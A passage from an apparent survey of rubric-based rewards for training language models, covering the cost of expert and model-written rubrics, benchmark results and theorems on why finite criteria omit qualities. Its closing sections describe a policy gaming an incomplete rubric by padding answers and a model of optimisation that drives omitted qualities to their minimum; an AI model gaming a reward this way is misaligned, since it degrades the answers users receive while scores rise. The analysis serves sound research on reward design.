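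Using language models as graders removes almost all of this cost. Wang and colleagues measured how much different models would cost to grade about half of ProfBench's 7,347 decisions. The totals ranged from a few cents to $62.64. The grader they chose, the open model GPT-OSS-120B, cost $0.70, or about a fiftieth of a cent per decision. The most expensive, Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning, cost about 1.7 cents per decision and agreed less well with the human graders than GPT-OSS-120B did.

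With 26 criteria per rubric, as in ResearchRubrics, one pass through the training set requires about 13.4 million grading decisions. At ProfBench's 2025 prices, they would cost less than $3,000 with the chosen grader and roughly $230,000 with the most expensive one. ProfBench's graders read around 1,600 tokens (word fragments) per decision, so both figures would be higher for the reports that ResearchRubrics tests, which run from 5,000 to over 50,000 tokens. Even so, using the chosen grader would cost far less than writing the rubrics by the 28-hour procedure.

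Rubrics are attractive for training because an expert writes the criteria once, and a model can then apply them millions of times at little cost. This works as long as the criteria still suit the answers the policy produces.

### Paying for revisions

If the criteria stop being suitable, the developer has to pay people again. For a training set in which every rubric goes through the same number of revisions, the total is:

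> total = cost of first draft + (number of revisions × cost of one revision)

The cost of a revision depends on how thorough it is. If an expert starts again and repeats the full 28 hours for each rubric, every revision adds another $90.5 million. A lighter revision might take a quarter as long, or seven hours per rubric. That fraction is an assumption, but even at this rate, four revisions would cost as much as the original drafting.

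Even when the first draft of a rubric is cheap, revising it is expensive, because the reviser has to read the policy's current answers. If the reviser reads and scores eight recent answers to each prompt at the speed of the JudgmentBench lawyers, each prompt would take 38 minutes. Reading and scoring alone would cost about $2 million for the whole set, more than twice as much as writing all the rubrics at $29.50 each.

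| Revisions of every rubric | 28-hour draft, full rewrite each time | 28-hour draft, seven-hour revisions | $29.50 draft, reading eight answers each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $90.5 million | $90.5 million | $0.95 million |
| 1 | $181 million | $113 million | $3.0 million |
| 3 | $362 million | $158 million | $7.1 million |
| 10 | $996 million | $317 million | $21 million |

Drafting happens once, so its share of the budget shrinks with each revision. After ten revisions (the last column), the first draft accounts for less than 5% of the total. Halving the cost of drafting would then save about half a million dollars, while halving the number of revisions would save $10 million.

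Ten revisions is a reasonable number for a method that updates rubrics during training. OnlineRubrics searches for new criteria each time the policy answers a prompt. If people did that work, they would have to revise every rubric once per pass through the training set.

The delay might be a bigger obstacle than the money. Revising all 32,325 rubrics at seven hours each would take about 226,000 hours, so a thousand experts working 40 hours a week would need nearly six weeks. Either training stops during that time and expensive hardware sits idle, or it continues and the experts finish rubrics for a policy that has since changed.

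Fully rewriting only 5% of the rubrics would be much cheaper, at about $4.5 million per round, provided the developer could tell which 5% needed it.

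## Using models and shared criteria to cut the labour

A language model can draft a short rubric for about two cents. At that price, rubrics for the 32,325 prompts in the earlier estimate would cost about $650, compared with $90.5 million under the 28-hour expert procedure. In between, an expert can edit a model's draft, or a group of experts can write one pool of criteria for many prompts. People can also skip the rubric and say which of two answers is better.

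### A model drafts and an expert edits

Models wrote the first drafts of OfficeTown's rubrics and many of FinancialAuditBench's. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes a version of this approach from Shi and colleagues (2025), in which experts refine each draft once and model graders then apply it to any number of answers. Human graders also agreed more with one another when they shared these rubrics.

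It is harder to find out how much time a generated draft saves. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) recommend that experts always review generated rubrics. They call the time saved "enormous" but don't measure it. They work for Handshake, which earns much of its money from AI training work.

A model's draft probably saves less labour than its finished look suggests, because it shortens the writing but not the research behind it. If the expert anchors on the draft, as Sharma and colleagues feared, the rubric also keeps the model's omissions. Listing the main requirements before reading the draft would probably reduce that risk.

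### Clinicians' rubrics and a model's

The clearest cost figures come from medicine. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) compares rubrics written by 20 clinicians with rubrics written by o3, an OpenAI model. Both sets were for grading notes from Hyperscribe, a program that turns a recorded consultation into updates to the patient's chart. Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, funded the work.

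Of the 823 cases, 736 came from real consultations and 87 were synthetic. For each case, a clinician read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five notes from different versions of Hyperscribe, and picked the best and the worst. The clinician then wrote the criteria, starting from an empty or pre-filled rubric. An automated grader used the rubric to score both notes three times, and the researchers accepted the rubric only if every score for the best note was higher than every score for the worst.

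The clinicians spent 919 hours on this over five months, which comes to $91,900 at $100 an hour. The cost per rubric depends on which rubrics one counts.

| Rubrics counted | Number | Minutes each | Cost each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that clinicians created | 5,797 | 9.5 | $15.85 |
| Accepted, according to the cost analysis | 3,108 | 17.7 | $29.57 |
| Validated, according to the description of the dataset | 3,060 | 18.0 | $30.03 |
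| Used in the comparison | 1,646 | 33.5 | $55.83 |

The last count is two rubrics, from different clinicians, for each of the 823 cases. The clinicians had produced more acceptable rubrics than the comparison needed. Shah and colleagues don't explain the difference of 48 between the two middle counts. They published a cost of $29.50 per accepted rubric, but each rubric they used cost nearly twice as much. Nearly half of the rubrics clinicians created never passed the acceptance test. Clinicians found it hard to separate the best note from the worst when the two were similar.

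The model received the same case material and wrote one rubric per case, each with four to six criteria. The 823 rubrics cost about $14, or $0.02 each. The researchers did not put them through the acceptance test.

To measure agreement, the researchers had seven successive versions of Hyperscribe write ten notes for every case. The grader scored each note with each of the two clinicians' rubrics and with the model's, producing three rankings of the same ten notes. The researchers compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.42 means 71% of pairs are in the same order.

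| Hyperscribe versions | Median score of the notes | Tau between two clinicians' rubrics | Tau between a clinician's rubric and the model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 83–84% | 0.47–0.57 | 0.34–0.44 |
| 5 to 7 | 94–95% | 0.38–0.43 | 0.42–0.46 |

For the first four versions, the clinicians' rubrics agreed better with each other than with the model's. For the last three, the model's rubrics agreed with a clinician's at least as well as another clinician's did. Shah and colleagues attribute part of this change to a ceiling effect. At least a quarter of the later scores were 100%, and rubrics are bound to disagree more about how to rank notes that are all nearly perfect.

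They attribute the rest to improvement in the model's rubrics. This is doubtful because the model wrote only one rubric per case, so they appear to have used the same 823 rubrics for all seven versions, with only the notes changing. The later notes may instead have differed in ways that the model's criteria happened to cover.

Some of the agreement was also built in, because every rubric, whoever wrote it, had to include one criterion on completeness and one on not repeating what was already in the chart. Those two make up between a third and a half of a model's rubric, which has four to six criteria.

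Two rubrics can rank notes identically without covering the same faults. If none of the ten notes for a case gets a drug dose wrong, a rubric with a dose criterion can produce the same ranking as one without it. The difference appears only when a later version of the program starts getting doses wrong. Shah and colleagues say that their result is about ranking, not clinical equivalence. They recommend using model-written rubrics for wide coverage and keeping some clinician-written rubrics to check them against.

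### What generated rubrics leave out

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looked more directly at what model-written rubrics miss. It uses 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. Without seeing the answers, annotators wrote a rubric for each prompt, usually with four to six criteria. Seven models then picked the better answer in each pair, once with rubrics they had written themselves and once with the human ones.

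The human rubrics raised accuracy by 22 to 28 percentage points, about 26 on average, on a task where guessing would score 50%. Zhang and colleagues also describe the gap as 27%, meaning percentage points. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, rose from 57.8% to 84.9%, a gain of 27.1 points, or 47% in relative terms.

The gap is probably smaller on everyday prompts, because Zhang and colleagues chose pairs of answers that are hard to judge. In many pairs, the worse answer was much longer, better formatted or more confident than the better one. Without a rubric, two of the seven models did worse than guessing.

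The missing criteria often concerned whether the model should do what the user asked at all. One user wrote, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. The human rubric gave credit for asking for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured an answer that assumed 3% and calculated a total. The gap between human and model rubrics was largest on safety prompts. Gemini 3 Flash judged 25.3% of the safety pairs correctly using rubrics it wrote with one method, and 91.3% using the human ones.

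Across five methods of generating rubrics, the models recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria. The best method started from broad criteria that people had chosen. Between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched nothing in the human rubrics. Zhang and colleagues call these hallucinations, though some may be valid requirements that the annotators missed.

Generating more rubrics did not help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% with four generated rubrics per prompt to 46.8% with 32. Human criteria were useful even in small numbers. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% accuracy with two criteria drawn at random from the human rubric, compared with 58.0% with a complete rubric it generated itself.

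A generated rubric can be worse than none. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, tested GPT-4o on 350 pairs from JudgeBench, a set of hard questions in reasoning, mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Its accuracy fell from 55.6% without a rubric to 42.9% with rubrics it had written from the prompt alone.

The drop occurred only with rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any answers. When it saw eight sample answers first, its accuracy rose to 66.8%. On a second benchmark, based on people's preferences between chatbot answers, seeing samples recovered most of the lost accuracy. GPT-4o scored 67.1% with no rubric, 55.2% with rubrics written from the prompt alone and 64.7% with rubrics based on samples.

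Models newer than GPT-4o have a similar problem. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 scored 61.1% on the RubricBench pairs without a rubric and 60.3% with its own.

Human authorship doesn't guarantee a good rubric either. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compares three sets of rubrics for scholarly questions by how well their scores agreed with human judgements. The paper's own rubrics won 70% of their head-to-head comparisons, rubrics that a model wrote from its own knowledge won 40%, and an existing set of human-written rubrics won 28%.

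### Getting better drafts from a model

Most attempts to improve generated rubrics start by showing the model some answers. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to produce about 110,000 rubrics in three stages.

In the first stage, a model drafts a rubric from the prompt, a reference answer and a list of drafting rules, such as one demand per criterion. In the second, several models write drafts this way, and a model merges them into one rubric, removing duplicates and resolving conflicts. In the third, a model makes the rubric harder by examining two of the highest-scoring answers and adding criteria that separate exceptional answers from excellent ones. For example, if the rubric already includes "Is the code correct?", the model might add a criterion about handling an unusual input efficiently. The final rubrics for medical and writing prompts average more than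 30 criteria each.

Li and colleagues trained the same 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on rubrics from each stage.

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 22.8 |
| One model's draft, with no added guidance | 60.9 |
| With drafting rules and a reference answer | 63.8 |
| With several models' drafts merged | 65.0 |
| With harder criteria added | 66.2 |

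The simplest drafts achieved 88% of the total gain, which seems to conflict with the poor results on RubricBench and JudgeBench. One likely explanation is that an untrained model's answers vary so widely in quality that even crude criteria are enough to tell them apart. The RubricBench pairs are much closer in quality, and as a policy improves, its answers may become just as hard to tell apart.

How rubrics are drafted still matters. When Li and colleagues kept the medical questions from *Rubrics as Rewards* but replaced the rubrics with their own, the trained model's HealthBench score rose from 47.7 to 62.1. Their best model scored 69.3, ahead of GPT-5's 67.2, but it had also learned from selected GPT-5.1 answers before the rubric training.

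RubricHub leaves out penalties because training with them lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the grader, which often misjudged negative criteria. A rubric for the burn prompt therefore could not penalise recommending butter unless its author reworded the fault as a positive criterion, as Gunjal and colleagues did.

Two other methods test each criterion on answers from a strong model and a weak one. If more than two of eight sample answers meet a criterion, Shen and colleagues split it, since it is probably too broad. They discard duplicates and criteria that favour the weak model, and give less weight to correlated criteria. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench to 73.3%.

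Rubricon starts with five draft rubrics and keeps the one whose criteria best separate the strong model's answers from the weak model's. To find gaps in that rubric, a model writes an answer designed to meet every criterion, and a model reviewer without access to the rubric lists what the answer still lacks. Those omissions become new criteria. Another step does the same with deliberately bad answers.

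Tkachenko and colleagues compared the resulting rubrics with expert rubrics on four benchmarks, using both to rank the same eight answers to each prompt. The average rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, rose from 0.36 for a single draft to 0.43 after two rounds of refinement. Much disagreement remained, although some of it may come from the expert rubrics. The researchers excluded ProfBench's chemistry tasks after finding vague criteria and inconsistent demands for numerical precision.

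Discarding criteria that favour the weak model assumes that the strong model is better in every respect that matters. If strong models tend to ramble or overstate their certainty, a good criterion that penalises these faults will look misaligned, and the filter may remove it.

### Sharing criteria between prompts

Experts can write one pool of criteria and let a model choose the relevant ones for each prompt, instead of writing a new rubric every time. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) built such a pool from criteria that physicians had already written for the part of HealthBench with tasks such as interpreting laboratory results and writing medical notes.

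The researchers used a program to group criteria with similar meanings. For example, criteria about invented patient details and invented test results both became part of a general rule against making up clinical information. After checking the groups by hand, the researchers had 29 criteria. For each new prompt, a model rates every criterion's relevance from 1 to 5 and keeps those above a threshold, which leaves an average of about 11.5 criteria per prompt. An answer gains a point for each positive criterion it meets and loses one for each fault.

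Selecting criteria, rather than using all 29 for every prompt, raised Qwen3-8B's score on held-out tasks of the same kind from 0.051 to 0.345. GPT-5, which saw the criteria only in its instructions and had no extra training, improved from 0.486 to 0.597. Irrelevant criteria apparently lowered scores, especially for the smaller model.

On held-out tasks, training with criteria selected from a shared pool worked about as well as training with the physicians' own prompt-specific rubrics, and better than training with rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote for each prompt. The researchers used physicians' rubrics, not the shared pool, for the final scores. However, they trained each version only once. They also put the criteria in the training prompts, so some of the benefit may have come from these instructions.

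A shared pool of criteria saves labour mainly on later prompts, because someone first has to find out which criteria recur. Health-SCORE relied on thousands of specific criteria that physicians had already written. Its own criteria contain few facts, so the grader has to know them. One requires "the correct differential diagnoses" without listing them, whereas a physician writing for a single case can name them. For the burn prompt, a general criterion against harmful advice rules out recommending butter only if the grader knows that butter is harmful. The criteria also carry equal points, so missing an emergency can lower the score no more than poor formatting does.

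Selection can also save time when people do the grading. In *A Scalable Framework for Evaluating Health Language Models* (2025), Mallinar, Heydari and colleagues at Google replaced rating scales with precise yes-or-no criteria and kept only those relevant to each case. Grading then took about half as long, but someone still has to write the criteria.

### Comparing answers without a rubric

People can also compare answers without writing any criteria. JudgmentBench, the study in which Yang and colleagues timed lawyers grading legal documents, tested this against rubrics from legal experts. For each of 30 tasks, the researchers instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write documents at three levels of quality (excellent, good and intermediate) in six respects, including precision, judgement and nuance. The lawyers scored the documents with a rubric on some tasks and compared them in pairs on others.

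| | Rubric scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the intended order | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling the lawyers' judgements | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per judgement | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

The rubrics did little better than chance. When Yang and colleagues compared documents from different levels on a single criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. The criteria may not have covered the qualities that the instructions varied. Experienced lawyers may also recognise a persuasive argument more easily than they can describe one in advance.

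The better documents were usually longer, so the researchers ran 300 more comparisons in which they reversed which document was longer. They estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. Without that part, the lawyers would have put roughly 56% of pairs in the intended order, close to the rubrics' 54%. This adjustment may be too large, because a better legal analysis often needs more space, and length may have helped the rubric scores too.

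The time saving also depends on the number of answers. For three answers, comparing every pair takes about six minutes and scoring each answer with the rubric takes 14. For 16 answers, comparing every pair would take nearly four hours, while scoring each one would take 76 minutes. People can rank a group without comparing every pair, but the policy keeps producing new answers during training, so the developer has to train a reward model on the comparisons or find a way to turn them into criteria.

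Sun and colleagues built a shared bank of criteria. They started with about 36,600 existing pairs of answers in which people had marked the better one, and had a model suggest criteria that told the two apart. They added learned weights and a small program that selects criteria for each prompt. Over three rounds, they looked for pairs that the bank got wrong or only just got right, and added criteria for them. They also generated plausible but worse answers to find faults the bank didn't yet cover.

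On RubricBench, the selected criteria gave 82.8% accuracy, compared with 83.1% for the human rubrics and 59.0% for rubrics the same grader wrote. On safety, they were less accurate than the human rubrics, at 83.8% against 92.5%. The training pairs came from the HelpSteer3 dataset, which also supplied some of RubricBench's pairs. Sun and colleagues removed overlapping text, but the test may still favour criteria learned from the same source. Their method still requires human work. At the JudgmentBench lawyers' speed, making 36,600 comparisons would take about 1,170 hours.

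### When a detailed rubric is worth writing

A model can grade with a detailed rubric without giving a separate verdict on every criterion. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of having models grade open-ended answers, using five models and four expert-graded benchmarks. The simplest method, which used a single rubric, reduced the error in scores the most, by 9 to 25 percentage points. Splitting the judgement into criteria consistently did worse. Grading a list of items sometimes helped with small models or long lists, but it had no general advantage.

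This fits Gunjal and colleagues' finding that a grader did best when it saw the whole rubric and gave one overall rating. The content of the rubric still matters. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) found that human rubrics written for a particular prompt were more accurate than less specific ones at telling good answers from bad. A developer who only needs an accurate score can write specific criteria and ask for one overall rating. A separate verdict on each criterion is more useful for finding out why an answer failed.

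Whether to write a rubric also depends on how much it will be reused. At $100 an hour, a 28-hour rubric costs $2,800, which would pay for about 875 comparisons at the lawyers' speed. For a few dozen answers, comparing them directly is much cheaper. A rubric makes more sense if a model will apply it to thousands of answers, or if it takes only 18 minutes to write.

For a large training set, the best use of limited expert time is probably writing a few criteria for the prompts where model-drafted criteria are weakest. RubricBench suggests starting with safety questions, impossible requests and prompts that lack essential information. A shared pool of criteria can cover recurring requirements, and models can draft the routine details.

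## Why a finite list of criteria leaves something out

More money and time would improve most rubrics but probably wouldn't make them complete. Some of the reasons come from watching people grade, and others are mathematical results, which are exact but prove less than people sometimes claim.

### Graders discover criteria by reading answers

Universities faced this problem long before AI developers did. *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (Sadler, 2009) considers student work that can be good in many different ways, such as essays, designs and field reports. Lecturers commonly publish a list of criteria in advance, score the work on each one and combine the scores. Sadler calls this analytic grading. In holistic grading, the lecturer first judges the work as a whole and then gives reasons.

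Sadler reports that experienced lecturers often find that their overall judgment of an essay conflicts with its scores on the criteria. An essay they consider brilliant may miss top marks on some criteria, while one they consider mediocre does well on all of them. Sometimes they can't explain the difference. At other times they know which quality was decisive, but it isn't on the list. Sadler calls this an "emergent" criterion. Using it would break an implicit promise to students that only the published criteria count, so some lecturers adjust the scores on the listed criteria until the total matches the grade they think is right.

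Sadler argues that every list of criteria is a sample. Published lists for written work commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, but one collection compiled from them had more than 50 and was still not exhaustive. Any list short enough to use leaves out most possible criteria, and some essays will have important features that it doesn't cover.

He proposes a strict test, under which a list is sufficient only if nobody can find or create outstanding work that does not excel on every criterion, or work that is strong on every criterion but not good. The burn rubric fails the second part, as the answer that opened with a lecture on skin showed. Even a list that passes has been checked only against the examples people have thought of so far.

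Sadler bases his observations on conversations with academics and doesn't count how often the conflicts occur. He also assumes that a piece of work has a "true" grade, which both methods try to approximate. A defender of the list could reply that the lecturer's overall impression is wrong, perhaps because a fluent style hid a weak argument. JudgmentBench gives this reply some support, since much of the lawyers' success at comparing documents was associated with length.

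His argument doesn't apply to some tasks. If students must devise a method for solving a technical problem, the lecturer may care only about whether the method works, how efficient it is and how well it handles difficult cases. Those three criteria then fully define quality.

A more practical response, recommended by *The complexity of grading student work* (2023), is for markers to identify their tacit criteria and communicate them to one another. This helps with qualities that some marker already has in mind, but not with those that nobody recognises until a piece of work displays them.

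Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed the same thing on a much shorter timescale, in sessions of about an hour. They gave nine professionals who build products with language models a tool called EvalGen, which suggests criteria, collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades on a model's answers, and writes automatic checks that match the grades. The supplied task was to extract named entities, such as people and companies, from 100 tweets.

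At least five of the nine participants wanted to change their criteria as they graded. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift". Participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad answers, and they reinterpreted existing ones. Two started by requiring every extracted entity to be a proper noun, then decided it was enough if most were. Another noticed that some answers kept the hashtag in "#Nike" while others gave only "Nike", and had to work out whether either was acceptable. This participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

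Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before people have judged some answers. That is a strong conclusion to draw from nine people and one small task. Eight of the nine said the tool's suggested criteria, which GPT-4 wrote from the prompt, reflected what they wanted. The participants who settled for "most" entities may have lowered their standard to fit the model. The criteria participants wanted to add are better evidence that the original lists had gaps.

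Reading some answers before writing the rubric helps, as GPT-4o's improvement after seeing eight sample answers suggests. Two of Shankar and colleagues' participants graded before choosing criteria, and one of them found rules that weren't in the prompt. But people who graded first kept refining their criteria afterwards, and some went back to change earlier grades. Reading a sample reveals only the faults in that sample, so the rubric will be incomplete if later answers contain new ones.

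### Faults are harder to list than merits

A prompt gives the rubric's author a good idea of what an answer should contain, but it puts almost no limit on what else an answer might say. Rezaei and colleagues observe that rubrics written before training tend to cover the qualities of an ideal answer more than undesirable ones.

A careful author can list the perhaps half a dozen pieces of advice that the user with the burned hand needs, but can't list everything false or distracting that an answer might add. A criterion against ice, butter and toothpaste doesn't cover an answer that recommends egg white. Another answer might wrongly claim that a burn without blisters never needs a doctor. An answer might also be entirely true but include so many warnings about rare complications that the user misses the instruction to use cool water.

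A finite list can be complete in a formal sense if it includes a general criterion such as "contains nothing false, misleading or irrelevant", which covers unlimited faults in a single line. "Is a good answer" would also make it complete. But a general criterion doesn't tell the grader which statements are false, so a grader that believes a false statement in the answer will mark the criterion as met. The argument that a finite list leaves something out therefore applies to specific criteria, which different graders can apply in the same way without expert knowledge. Adding a general criterion broadens a rubric's coverage but makes its checks less precise.

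Some researchers think faults are easier to list than merits. Chen and colleagues describe work by Ikezogwo and colleagues (2026), who reward a policy by counting its errors. They reason that even when a task has many good answers, the errors follow narrower patterns than the merits do. There are countless good ways to write a requested birthday poem, but a large share of the bad poems might get the name wrong, ignore the requested length or fall back on clichés.

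The two views are compatible, because Ikezogwo and colleagues count errors in a finished answer, which makes a limited number of statements that a capable grader can check one by one. Someone writing a static rubric has to predict the errors instead. Prediction may still work well enough if a policy makes the same few mistakes most of the time, but the rubric writer would have to read the policy's answers to learn which mistakes those are.

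Merits are not always easy to foresee either. The limewater rubric, for instance, had no criterion for a useful remark that one answer added. Faults and merits differ by degree in this respect, and they differ more for factual questions than for creative tasks.

### A reward that no weighted sum can follow

*CARMO* (Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues, 2024) proves a theorem about every finite list of criteria. The theorem is part of the case for the CARMO method, in which a language model writes new criteria for each query before it scores the answers.

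The theorem treats each criterion as a function that assigns a number to every pair of query and answer. The "true reward", meaning the real quality of the answer, is another such function. For any finite set of criteria c₁ to cₙ, there is some true reward that has zero correlation with every score of this form:

> score = α₁c₁ + α₂c₂ + … + αₙcₙ + β

The α's are weights and β is a constant. However the developer chooses them, the score predicts that true reward no better than a single fixed guess would.

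Four equally likely answers and one criterion are enough to show how this can happen.

| Answer | Criterion c | True reward R |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | −1 |

Half of the answers that meet the criterion are good, and so are half of those that don't. The products c × R are 1, −1, 0 and 0, which average zero. R also averages zero, so the covariance of c and R is zero. For any score αc + β, the average squared error is:

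> mean of (R − αc − β)² = mean of R² + mean of (αc + β)² = 1 + mean of (αc + β)²

The cross terms disappear because both R and c × R average zero. The last term can't be negative, so the smallest possible error is 1, the variance of R. This happens when α and β are both zero, which means ignoring the criterion and always guessing the average of R.

The general proof works the same way. Weighted sums of n criteria, plus a constant, form a space of at most n + 1 dimensions. The possible rewards for N distinct answers form a space of N dimensions. If N is greater than n + 1, some nonzero reward is at right angles to the constant and all the criteria, so it is uncorrelated with every score. A rubric with 26 criteria therefore misses some possible reward once there are 28 distinct answers.

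The theorem fails when there are too few answers. If there are only two and the criterion scores them differently, a suitable weight and constant can reproduce any reward exactly. Gupta and colleagues assume in their proof that a direction is left over, without stating that this requires enough answers. Language allows so many different answers that the condition hardly matters in practice.

The theorem's restriction to weighted sums matters more. Suppose a user wants a letter with a consistent tone, formal or informal, and the two criteria are "opens formally" and "closes formally". Good letters meet both criteria or neither. If all four combinations are equally common, quality has zero correlation with any weighted sum of the two criteria. Yet a grader who sees both verdicts can identify every good letter by checking whether they match. In Gunjal and colleagues' best-performing version,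 the grader read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating. That grader could in principle use a rule like this, so the theorem doesn't rule out the version's success.

The theorem also shows only that a reward escaping the chosen criteria exists, not that such a reward is likely. The proof constructs one for that purpose, whereas rubric writers choose criteria because they expect good answers to meet them. It would be very strange if the true reward had no correlation with telling the burned user to run cool water over the hand. Chen and colleagues go too far when they infer that the probability of a fixed rubric matching the true reward approaches zero as tasks become more diverse, because the theorem assigns no probabilities to rewards. Gupta and colleagues present the theorem as insight into how fixed criteria can fail, and they say it doesn't refute the performance of such criteria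 in complex real settings.

A rubric is more likely to capture part of the true reward than none of it. If the true rewards of the four answers were 3, 1, 1 and −1, the criterion would have a correlation of 0.71 with them and explain half of their variance, but it would miss the other half. The size of the part a real rubric misses matters in practice, and the theorem can't show how large it is.

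It is also doubtful that changing the criteria avoids the theorem. Gupta and colleagues say it can, in a corollary and an informal conjecture, but any new finite list will also miss some other reward. The theorem applies even to CARMO's own scores. Once developers have fixed the model that writes the criteria and the model that applies them, the procedure assigns one number to each query and answer. That number can be treated as a single criterion, so by the theorem there is a true reward uncorrelated with it.

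Revising a list can still help, because the theorem allows the missed reward to differ from list to list. People who want burn advice have one particular reward in mind, and a new criterion can capture more of it if whoever writes it has learned something about what those people want. A model that adds criteria without that information may miss as much as before.

### How far omitted criteria can misdirect training

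Rezaei and colleagues have a result that deals with training directly. They use it to motivate OnlineRubrics, their method of adding criteria while training runs. They suppose that the true reward is a weighted sum over a complete list of yes-or-no criteria, of which the rubric contains only some. Training follows a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters increases the average reward fastest. A policy trained on the rubric follows the gradient of the listed criteria alone. Their Proposition 1 limits the resulting error:

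> length of (true gradient − rubric gradient) ≤ G × (sum of the absolute weights of the omitted criteria)

G measures how sensitive the probabilities of the policy's answers are to changes in its parameters. G is fixed for a given policy, so the limit then varies only with the omitted weights.

If the rubric omits two criteria with weights of 3 and 1, the limit is 4G. Adding the first criterion at its proper weight reduces this to G. The same reasoning covers mistakes in the weights. Adding the first criterion with a weight of 5 instead of 3 leaves an error of 2 on that criterion and 1 on the other, so the limit is 3G. Adding only an irrelevant criterion with a weight of 2 raises the limit to 6G, so a longer rubric isn't necessarily closer to the true reward.

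To prove the bound, let Y be the total weight of the omitted criteria that an answer meets, which here can be 0, 1, 3 or 4. The gradient error is the average of Y multiplied by the direction that makes each answer more likely. Those directions average to zero, so subtracting the mean of Y from each answer's Y does not change the error. The error is therefore at most G times the standard deviation of Y, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. That standard deviation is no larger than the root mean square of Y, which is no larger than the sum of the omitted criteria's weights.

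In this last step, Rezaei and colleagues' printed proof uses equals signs where it needs "at most". For example, if half of all answers meet each omitted criterion, independently of the other, the standard deviation of Y is about 1.6, its root mean square is about 2.5 and the sum of the weights is 4. The proposition still holds, but the limit is looser than the equals signs imply. Y always stays within a range of 4, so its standard deviation can't exceed 2 and the limit could be halved.

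An upper bound on the error doesn't show that the error is large. If every answer meets both omitted criteria, Y is always 4, so its standard deviation is zero and the rubric gradient is exactly right, even though the proposition allows an error of up to 4G. The same is true if no answer meets either criterion. An omitted criterion affects the gradient only if the policy's answers differ on it.

A small error at each step can still lead to a bad result after thousands of steps. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent should reach a goal with a large reward, but reaching it commits the agent to a long time in an unrewarding state. If the reward function also gives a small reward for a stepping stone on the way, the agent gets more reward on average by staying at the stepping stone forever. The error in this example is an added reward rather than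 a missing one, but it is still a reason not to judge a rubric by the size of the weights it omits.

The proposition leaves out parts of real training too, such as GRPO's division by each group's spread and its cap on step size. It also assumes that a complete list of criteria exists, which Sadler's lecturers had trouble producing. Rezaei and colleagues claim only that adding criteria can tighten the limit, not that their method recovers the full list.

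### When qualities compete

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, explain how an omission can make things worse, rather than just fail to improve them. In their model, a person cares about several qualities of the world and always prefers more of each, but a machine raises a score that includes only some of them as high as it can. Every quality uses some of a limited supply of resources, and each has a minimum below which it can't fall.

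If this process settles at a final state, every omitted quality ends up at its minimum. Suppose one were still above its minimum. The machine could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to improve a quality that is in the score. The score would rise, so the state wasn't final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content online. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four values can sum to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is the hardest. The designers score only revenue and engagement. The table uses invented starting values and a minimum of zero for each of the four.

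| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score rises throughout, but the true value rises and then falls below where it started. Anyone who watched only the score could not tell that the true value had begun to fall.

In this example the damage stops when diversity and well-being reach zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the conditions under which the damage has no limit. Roughly, any kind of change, taken far enough, must lead to a world that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one quality left out of the score must be able to fall far enough. If both conditions hold, optimising any incomplete score eventually pushes the true value below any given level. Diminishing returns on each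 quality, together with some technical assumptions, are enough to meet the first condition.

Answers from a language model also have limits, since there may be a length cap and readers run out of patience. A policy trained on the burn rubric can gain points by adding warning signs and details about timing until an answer happens to satisfy criteria 2 and 4. Those additions compete for the reader's attention with the instruction to use cool water, and each additional specific claim could be wrong.

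The comparison has limits. Real training stops long before the score reaches its maximum, and many set-ups penalise the policy for moving too far from the starting model. Early in training, answers contain so many unnecessary words that a policy can often improve on several qualities at once. Some omitted qualities, such as correct spelling, take up almost no space, so the policy gains nothing by sacrificing them.

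One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine is to have the machine hold every omitted quality constant, so that any increase in a suitably chosen score is a real improvement. This is hard to arrange for qualities nobody has identified. The penalty for moving away from the starting model is a crude attempt to hold them constant, and it also holds back improvements.

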